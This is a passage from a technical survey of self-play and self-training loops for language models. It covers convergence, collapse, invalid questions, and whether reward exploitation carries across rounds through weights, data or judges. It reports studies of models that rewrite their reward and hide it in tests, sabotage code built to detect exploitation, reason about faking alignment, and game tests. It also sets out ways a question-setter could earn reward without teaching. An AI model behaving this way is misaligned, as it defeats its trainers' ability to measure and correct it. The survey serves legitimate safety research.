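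Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. If a translation leaves out a condition, Lean may accept a proof of a different theorem from the one intended. If the translated assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows, and a model could earn rewards by looking for contradictions instead of proving the intended theorem. Developers can screen for this by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. They also have to reject proofs that use Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step, which Lean accepts with only a warning.

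An exact check doesn't stop a prover's output from narrowing. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 2025 system that trains on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty, produced less varied proofs in the later stages of training. Its developers averaged the weights of several saved models to restore some of the variety.

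## Does self-play converge, and to what?

In self-play, the model supplies its own opponents or problems, so the task can get harder as the model improves. This is meant to get past the plateau of expert iteration, but the changing task makes it harder to tell whether the model has improved or only changed. The theory is clearest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

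### Cycling in zero-sum games

Let $u(x,y)$ be a player's average payoff when it uses strategy $x$ against an opponent using $y$, and let $v$ be its payoff when both play optimally. The exploitability of $x$ is how far below $v$ the worst possible opponent can push it:

$$\text{exploitability}(x)=v-\min_y u(x,y).$$

Exploitability is zero only for an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, while choosing each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

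In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always trains to beat its latest version cycles through the three moves. Each version can be beaten every time, but over a full cycle the player uses each move equally often, so its average strategy is the equilibrium. This works only because the payoffs are symmetric. If a win with rock were worth 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The player would still go through the same cycle, so its average strategy would still use each move a third of the time, and an opponent who always played rock would gain an average of a third of a point per game against it.

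Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, corrects this. Each player gives the best reply to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. Julia Robinson proved that the players' average strategies then approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock and replies to its own history gets these results:

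| Rounds | Exploitability of the latest move | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

The latest move never improves. Around round 1,000, the player repeats one move 78 times in a row before switching.

This matters for neural networks because developers normally deploy the latest policy, not an average of every earlier one. One way to make the latest policy converge is to penalise it for moving away from a reference policy. *GARIP* compares several choices of reference. A fixed reference gives convergence, but only to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, instead uses a snapshot of its policy that it replaces periodically. A fixed reference also stabilised training on circular preferences in the earlier simulations.

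### Strong against itself, weak against a stranger

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind announced in 2017, is the best-known success of self-play. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. A search program guided by a neural network played both sides of each game, and the network learned to predict the moves the search chose and the final result. In results published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It also won 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

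These results measure strength against particular opponents, whereas exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the program, and the two can differ widely. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program trained much like AlphaZero, by training a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

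The attacker lured KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring in time. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat a top Go program without a computer's help. Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so Go has the same kind of cycle as rock-paper-scissors.

KataGo's self-play probably missed the weakness because a strong player rarely has a reason to build such a position. If neither side builds it, the network doesn't learn to defend against it, however many games it plays.

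In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The attackers won 91% of games against a version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, 81% against a version whose training alternated with the training of new attackers, and 78% against a system with a different network architecture. The defences worked better against the attacks they had trained on, so testing only against old attackers would have overstated how well they worked. Even repeated training against attackers didn't bring exploitability close to zero in the time available.

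### Playing against last round's model

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model against an earlier version of itself. In each round, the previous model answers prompts that already have human-written answers. Training then treats the human answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected, using a loss with the same form as DPO's.

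The formula for DPO's exact optimum shows where this loop leads. For any two responses, let $g_t$ be the difference between the model's log-odds and those of the human data. If the previous model also serves as the reference, then

$$g_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)g_t.$$

With $\beta=2$, the gap halves every round, and once the model matches the human data, the gap stays at zero. With $\beta$ below one half, exact optimisation would overshoot by a growing amount, so a loop with a small $\beta$ depends on training stopping short of the optimum. SPIN uses a loss similar to that of the DPO loop that amplified traits, but SPIN's target is fixed. The DPO loop trained the model to prefer the newest model's answers to the original model's, which multiplied each difference by $1+1/\beta$.

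In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as provably converging to the distribution of the human data it trains on. That data therefore keeps the model from drifting but also limits how good it can get. In the original experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with smaller gains in later rounds.

Self-play methods that converge in theory have not always been stable in practice. *Space* (2025) reports that SPIN's performance peaked at iteration 2 and then declined. It attributes the decline to a training objective that becomes uninformative as the model's answers grow closer to the human ones. If the two answers are identical, the loss is the same whatever the model's weights are, so it provides no training signal. Strictly, this argument applies only to identical pairs. If the answers are separate draws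 from the same distribution, the expected loss is still lowest when the model doesn't change, but the useful signal becomes small, and random differences between the sampled answers can outweigh it.

### Models that set their own problems

SPIN needs human answers, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the human problems and the human answers with programs. One model proposes a short Python program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to find the output. The same model then practises three tasks: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a known output, and writing a program that fits several examples.

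If the solver succeeds on a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the proposer earns $1-s$, except that it earns nothing when $s$ is 0. This favours hard problems that the solver sometimes solves. The executor also checks the solver's answers.

Two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although their new training used only code. Combined gains in the coding-specialised models grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero" in the name refers only to the new training data, since the models had already learned from large amounts of human text.

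*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found that models trained through self-play did better than the original models with few attempts per problem, but worse with many. This is the usual sign of sharpening, though the drop at many attempts wasn't statistically significant. Entropy also fell during training, but more slowly when the proposer wasn't trained.

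Chae and colleagues also argue that the loop can't produce solutions outside the original model's range. Taken strictly, this argument rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. In practice, as in expert iteration, the loop can reach a new solution only if training on easier problems first makes that solution more likely.

### R-Zero and its disappearing labels

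R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets questions for another, removes the executor too. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the solver answer each new question ten times. If a fraction $p$ of the answers match the most common one, the question-setter earns

$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. After training, the question-setter writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those with three to seven matching answers and trains the solver on them, using the majority answer as the label.

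These are the average scores on mathematics tests, with 15 solver updates per round:

| Model size | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model ended below its peak. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models decline later. This conclusion rests on only three model sizes, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored almost the same in rounds 1 and 2.

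Some of the gain came without training the question-setter. In a separate comparison, questions from an untrained copy gave the 4-billion-parameter model a third of the full improvement and an 8-billion-parameter model about two thirds.

Meanwhile, judged against GPT-4o's answers, the accuracy of the labels fell from 79% in round 1 to 63% in round 3. The solver is less reliable on harder questions, so some decline would occur even if the question-setter worked perfectly.

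Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds and found a second cause. Many of its questions had no correct answer because they left out a condition, contradicted themselves or used an ambiguous definition. The share of questions that GPT-5.6-Sol rated valid fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5.

The reward encourages ambiguous questions. If a question has two equally plausible readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the question-setter earns the maximum reward of 1. A sound question on which 90% of answers agree earns only 0.2. Training on the sound question can improve the solver, but better mathematical skill cannot resolve the ambiguity in the other question.

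The filter that chooses training questions has the same flaw. In round 5, only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Huang and colleagues described the filter as a form of quality control, because very low agreement often indicates a bad question. In their test, removing it lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4, which supports keeping it. A filter can improve the difficulty of the questions while also increasing the share that are invalid.

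To check whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained a solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid. They then repeated the training after GPT-5.6-Sol repaired those 507, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The final average was 46.5 with the original questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

But invalid questions can't explain the whole decline. In round 10, 49% of R-Zero's questions were still valid, but the majority answer was right for only 2.1% of those, so only about 1% of all questions were both valid and correctly labelled. The solver still averaged 34.6 on ordinary mathematics tests, so it hadn't lost all its ability. The question-setter may have moved toward valid questions that the solver gets wrong in consistent ways, because it gets the same reward when the solver splits between two wrong answers as when it splits between a right answer and a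 wrong one.

### How a question-setter can earn rewards without teaching

An external check removes the false labels, but the question-setter's goal can still differ from the solver's progress. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a loop around real software projects and explained why they wouldn't want it to run to its logical end.

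In one self-play loop, a 32-billion-parameter model puts bugs into existing code, weakens the tests that would reveal them, and then tries to repair the code. Automatic checks confirm that the original tests pass before the change, that some fail afterwards, and that every file in the change contributes to the bug. Over 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written bug reports and tests.

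If the solver fixes a valid bug in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the bug-setter earns $1-(1+\alpha)s$, or $-\alpha$ if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.8. With $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$1-(1+\alpha)\big[p+(1-p)^G\big].$$

The second term in the brackets is the chance that every attempt fails. Setting the slope to zero gives $(1-p)^{G-1}=1/G$. For eight attempts, the solver success rate that is best for the bug-setter is about 26%, whatever the value of $\alpha$ (Wei and colleagues put it at around 20%). The bug-setter therefore gains most if it can hold the solver at about 26% indefinitely.

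The bug-setter can earn its maximum reward while giving the solver nothing to learn. The most direct way is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give the same result on every run doesn't solve the problem, because the test can compute a seemingly random number from the text of the solver's code. Even if the bug-setter can't change the tests, it can insert a random failure into the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

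Another strategy, which Wei and colleagues call "tunnel-vision", works even when the question-setter has few options and every problem is sound. The question-setter picks one kind of problem and makes it longer, for example by adding digits to a multiplication, or chains ordinary tasks together and requires the solver to complete them all. If the solver succeeds at each task 80% of the time, it completes a chain of six 26% of the time. When it improves to 90%, a chain of 13 has almost the same success rate. The problems stay about as hard for the solver as it improves, but they cover nothing new.

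This is why the success of self-play in Go doesn't automatically carry over to self-play with a question-setter. Developers want a program to play a zero-sum game like Go optimally, but they may have no use for optimal play by a question-setter.

The argument describes what a sufficiently capable question-setter could do, but the experiments don't show one inventing a random test. In practice, rewarding difficulty barely mattered. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-setter only for passing the validity checks, the solver did almost as well. They suggest that the bug-setter can learn little about how to improve its bugs from a single noisy success rate. Chae and colleagues also found that difficulty targets had limited influence. Giving Absolute Zero's proposer R-Zero's reward, which peaks at a 50% success rate, lowered final accuracy by 2%.

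Wei and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Base the problems on large and varied real-world material, such as existing software projects.
- Limit how far training moves the question-setter from its original instructions, so that it learns to write valid problems of roughly suitable difficulty but not to exploit the reward.
- Keep using current human language in training if the model has to communicate with people, because self-play can drift toward a private language.

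Their tests of different instructions support the first remedy. Simply asking the model to introduce bugs mostly produced trivial one-line changes and gave the worst results. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and adding bugs based on the project's real history worked best. But all the versions improved on the original model, and measurement noise of about 2 points makes small differences uncertain.

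*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a third role, a "Guide", to the loop. The question-setter writes problems related to a specific target problem, and the Guide scores them for relevance. This makes it harder for the question-setter to earn rewards with difficult but pointless problems.

### Does the gate or the reward decide survival?

A developer can intervene by controlling which problems enter training or by changing how the loop scores answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested these interventions separately on a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote programs and predicted their outputs. To control the problems, it used a gate that let a program into the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter.

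Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earned reward by matching the program's true output, while an ungrounded one earned more when more of its 16 answers agreed. The question-setter earned more when the solver failed, and failure was judged against either the true output or the output the question-setter had claimed. They ran the experiment in Python and in a small artificial language whose programs return a single whole number. The table gives final accuracy from one run per setting.

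| Question-setter | Solver | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Artificial language, gate on | Artificial language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | – | 0.6% | – | 58% |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

The original model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. Every run with the gate improved on these scores, and every Python run without it collapsed.

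The collapses had two causes. An ungrounded solver learned to agree on wrong answers. In Python, its agreement was nearly perfect and its accuracy near zero within about 200 steps. A grounded solver failed because the pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, which left no stable answer to learn. The artificial language rules out such programs by design, and grounded solvers trained in it stayed close to their starting accuracy without a gate.

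Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without one. A strict gate is probably sufficient only under conditions like theirs. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training collapsed on DAPO, a set of well-formed problems written by people, so valid questions alone don't guarantee stability. Late in Pu and colleagues' training, less than 1% of proposed programs entered the pool, so the solver was mostly practising on old problems. This may have helped stability, since small problem sets made majority voting safer in He and colleagues' experiments. Pu and colleagues' runs also lasted at most 700 steps.

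The second part depends on the rewards they tested. Their question-setter got the highest reward when the solver never succeeded, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for impossible problems. A different reward might have produced fewer useless programs, but a program with random output would still not have been a good exercise.

They also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox", in which, without a gate, an ungrounded solver collapsed faster when the question-setter's reward used true outputs. They suggest that this reward led to clean, well-structured programs on which the solver could quickly reach a consensus. The evidence is a difference in speed between single runs. In the artificial language, the loop with the grounded question-setter ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the loop with the ungrounded one, so grounding the question-setter may have sped up collapse in one setting and limited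 it in another.

Next they let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate, with both roles ungrounded. Accuracy was 67.4% when no failed programs got through, 66.8% with 5%, 65.1% with 20% and 0.4% with 40%. The loop tolerated some bad data before it failed abruptly. In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was only 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under a strict gate throughout. It would be odd for letting failed programs through to do more damage when it starts later, so chance differences between runs may be large.

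Even with a strict gate, the grounded loop levelled off at about step 440. It improved quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly by reusing old problems. The gate prevented collapse, but it couldn't make the question-setter produce new problems that the solver could learn from.

### Keeping the questions new

Repetition is also hard to detect. In R-Zero, the five most common types of question made up 17% of the solver's training questions in round 1 and 69% in round 5. R-Zero penalises similarly worded questions in proportion to their share of the batch, but a question-setter can avoid the penalty by rewording the same exercise. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's method split the most common type into 22 groups. If such a type filled 22% of a batch, a single group would incur a penalty of 0.22, while 22 equal groups would incur only 0.01 each. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this problem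 "Diversity Illusion" and compares questions by the reasoning skills they require.

*OCNR*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, focuses on repetition across rounds. It trains a detector on the solver's internal representations of problems the solver has already seen, and penalizes the question-setter if a new problem looks too familiar. According to the paper, this prevents the usual decline and lets models improve over many more rounds.

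Li and colleagues compared these methods with their own, R-Quest, which checks questions for both validity and novelty. R-Quest first trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. During self-play, if most of the solver's responses to a question are "INVALID", the question gets a negative reward and doesn't enter training. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the question gets no reward if it is essentially the same exercise as any of them. The table shows each method's best mathematics average within five rounds.

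| Method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | OctoThinker, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |
| R-Quest without novelty check | 51.0 | – |
| R-Quest without validity check | 50.3 | – |

OCNR and R-Diverse barely beat R-Zero here, and OCNR fell slightly behind it on the second model. But these are best scores, so they don't show what happens after the peak, where OCNR should help most. It may prevent a decline without raising the peak much.

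Over ten rounds on the Qwen model, R-Zero fell to 34.6, while R-Quest reached its highest score, 51.9, in the final round. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds without its validity check, and declined without its novelty check but stayed above the original model. From round 4 onward, at least 94.5% of the full method's questions were valid, and in round 10 its majority answers were right for 54.7% of the valid questions.

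These results agree with Pu and colleagues' finding that control over the training data matters a great deal, even when the gate is a trained model instead of a code executor. The gate relies on an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the questions that taught the solver to recognise flaws. The loop mixes some of those examples into every later round. The solver's ability to judge validity also has to keep up with the question-setter. With a frozen validity judge, the best mathematics average was 49.9, slightly below the 50.3 reached with no validity check.

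A stricter novelty check didn't help either. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch has a 43% chance of passing with eight comparisons and a 19% chance with 16. The stricter version produced more varied questions but lower scores in every round that Li and colleagues compared. They suspect that it also rejected harder versions of familiar exercises, which a solver may need to keep improving.

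## Does exploitation learned in one round carry into the next?

A model that earns reward by writing ambiguous questions harms training while that reward is in force. It might also keep writing them after the reward ends, so that the next round starts with a model already inclined to exploit. Exploitation can carry into the next round in three ways, and testing for each requires a different kind of evidence.

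| Route | How exploitation reaches the next round | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training continues from a model that learned to exploit | The model exploits new tasks, or misbehaves elsewhere, more than a model trained the same way without the loophole |
| Training data | The next model learns from the exploiting model's outputs | A fresh model trained on those outputs exploits more than one trained on an honest model's outputs |
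| Evaluator | Exploitation changes the judge or reward model | The changed judge scores the same answers higher than before, while trusted ratings don't rise |

Resetting to the original model each round blocks the first route but not the other two. Compounding is a stronger claim than carry-over because it requires the effect to grow from round to round.

### Through the weights

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. An early one rewarded agreement with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had not had during training. It rewrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also altered the tests in a way that hid the change. A model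 that had not trained on the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials, so the exploitation had carried over from the earlier environments to a new task. Training the model to stop gaming the early environments reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or in documents it trained on. One trick ends the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's production training.

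Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training never rewarded. In 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward exploitation. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour.

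Preventing the exploitation stopped the spread, and so did safety training on a wide enough range of situations. Ordinary chat-based safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in some agentic tasks. A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, adds a line to the training prompt saying that exploitation is acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. *Inoculation Prompting* suggests that when the prompt already accounts for a behaviour, learning it puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

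Later work has reproduced parts of this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The five runs that learned to exploit ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to exploit.

They also tried to inoculate the model in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploitation as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model defended that view even when challenged, so a developer who asked for its opinions between rounds would have concluded that the treatment had worked. But when the model later learned to exploit, it became more misaligned than the untreated models, at 0.37 to 0.55.

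Evidence from other models is weaker. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic design at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to exploit under most settings, but average misalignment was only 4–6% even in the runs with the most egregious examples. When the models learned about the tricks from documents instead, the two OLMo models averaged 6–13%, while the two GPT-OSS models never learned to exploit. Much of the average came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague for a compliance violation. In one OLMo run, the model did this 65% of the time but scored below 6% on the other three measures listed. The inoculation results were too unclear to confirm or contradict Anthropic's.

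*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on examples of exploitation, it scored 0% on the paper's main misalignment measure. But an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active, which the paper treats as a possible early warning.

Learning to exploit one reward can also make a model more likely to exploit another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game code tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These experiments resemble a self-training loop more closely than a test about framing colleagues does, because later rounds usually bring new tasks with their own loopholes.

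A model can pass tests between rounds and still carry over exploitation it learned earlier. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples. Later training on 10,000 benign examples left similar hidden misalignment, as did inoculation prompts. These experiments trained models to imitate bad examples instead of using reinforcement learning, and examples drawn from the model's own outputs left less hidden misalignment. Still, tests between rounds should include prompts that resemble the training tasks.

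Corrections may come too late once a policy has learned to exploit its reward, as with the overoptimised policies that didn't recover under a better reward model. Catching exploitation during the round is safer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) searched its environments for loopholes before training, then gave zero reward to any attempt that its grader confirmed as exploitation. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run, but this figure excludes exploits the grader missed.

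### Through the training data

A loop that resets its weights can still pass on exploitation through the examples it keeps. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which a model writes a program and can also edit the file that checks the program. They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

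Before fine-tuning on these examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on the filtered examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B went from almost never cheating to cheating in 96% of attempts, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. On HumanEval, a separate programming test, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that a monitor judged to be exploits also rose, from 3% to 38%. There the model copied expected answers into its code instead of overriding the checker, as it had in the arithmetic game.

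When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any version. This filtering required one correct check of every training example.

That remedy works because the exploit is visible in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described models passing on traits through data with no visible sign of them, which they called subliminal learning. They prompted a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. A misaligned model also passed on some of its misalignment, even after the researchers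 removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect was strong when teacher and student shared a base model and usually absent otherwise. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is small. On any input $x$, the two models' outputs differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

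$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves partly along it, whatever $x$ is about. Removing every mention of owls changes which inputs remain, but not the sign of this expression. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, so the guarantee no longer applies. The result covers only a small step, and moving in the teacher's direction doesn't ensure that any particular trait will appear.

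Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared base model, but that sharing one makes a large difference. They trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by teacher models that had a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for that animal than any control model did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by 0.8 points. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences didn't transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

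Part of the signal may be spread across many examples. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's responses, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A screen that inspects examples one at a time would miss this signal, because each sequence is just a list of ordinary numbers. In other models, the transfer seems to depend more on the order of the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the effect.

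Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the prompt and on how many weights they trained. In one setting, a Qwen model named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to its original 9%. They saw no transfer when they updated all the weights, and concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they updated all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

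Self-training loops meet the main condition automatically, since each model trains on the output of a closely related model. But most of these experiments test preferences for animals, and none shows a specific exploit passing through unrelated data. Content filters also have a more general weakness. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

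### Through the evaluator

A judge can change without being retrained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. The two repeated this five times for each of 23 essays. Three people then scored each version without seeing the other versions.

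The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last revision the human scores fell. The human ratings kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human raters', so the same model scored the same essays higher when it had seen the conversation.

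The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on whether author and judge saw the same history. It grew when both saw one previous version or both saw three. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though the pair had more information in total than when each saw only one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the grading criteria in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were less inflated, and human scores were rising again by the end.

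Clearing the conversation would remove this drift, because the weights never changed. The drift lasts if the inflated scores are used to select training data, or if the judge is trained, as when the Meta-Rewarding judge learned to grade more generously. An evaluator can also improve between rounds. The loop in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) attacks each grading rubric and repairs it before the model trains on it. It found 12,147 exploits, a third of which contained false statements that no criterion penalised. The two models trained this way beat a simpler self-improvement baseline by 10.9 and 12.4 points on a medical test.

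### From carry-over to compounding

The experiments on all three routes show carry-over, but mostly across a single step, such as from one set of tasks to another or from a contaminated dataset to one later round of training. Denison and colleagues used several stages, but they chose each stage to reward worse behaviour than the last, so the escalation didn't come from the loop. Roe and colleagues' DPO loop made traits grow over many rounds, but it involved no exploitation of a reward.

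Exploitation may not automatically compound across rounds, because under GRPO the model learns nothing more from a task once it cheats successfully on every attempt. In Jose and Stastny's runs on the document-trained model, misalignment stopped rising when exploitation reached about 100%. For misalignment to rise further, the model would need new tasks on which it doesn't yet cheat every time, and a self-play loop could supply them.

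The clearest growth over several steps comes from agents that share code without any retraining. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave each new agent $k$ passing programs from the previous one as examples. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheating example, and $u_0$ its chance of passing when it has seen none. If cheating programs are a small fraction of those that pass, each step multiplies that fraction by about

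$$\mathcal R=\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

With five examples and $\theta_1=0.1$, cheating spreads among agents that otherwise pass 30% of the time ($\mathcal R\approx1.7$) and dies out among those that pass 80% of the time ($\mathcal R\approx0.6$), because their honest programs displace the cheating ones. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions did generally dilute the cheating. But on hard tasks, cheating grew along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents even after the original cheating model was gone, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive. Cheating could spread by the same rule in a loop that fine-tuned on such programs, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

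Exploitation can also decline as a system improves itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose changes to its own program code, with the underlying language model fixed. They accepted a change only if it raised scores on data hidden from the agent being modified. Over seven accepted changes, the agent went from exploiting its reward in 55% of separate test cases to 32% (about 21 to 12 of 38). With so few cases and only one run, chance may account for some of the drop. In the final version, every code-writing prompt also included a statement that hidden data would decide the model's score, but they didn't establish which changes were responsible for the decline.

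## Which measurements warn of failure early?

Exploitation is easier to stop in the round where it begins than after a model has learned it. A useful warning therefore appears early enough to act before true performance falls, and it rarely appears in healthy runs. Ideally, it can also be measured without correct answers, since many self-training loops exist because correct answers are scarce.

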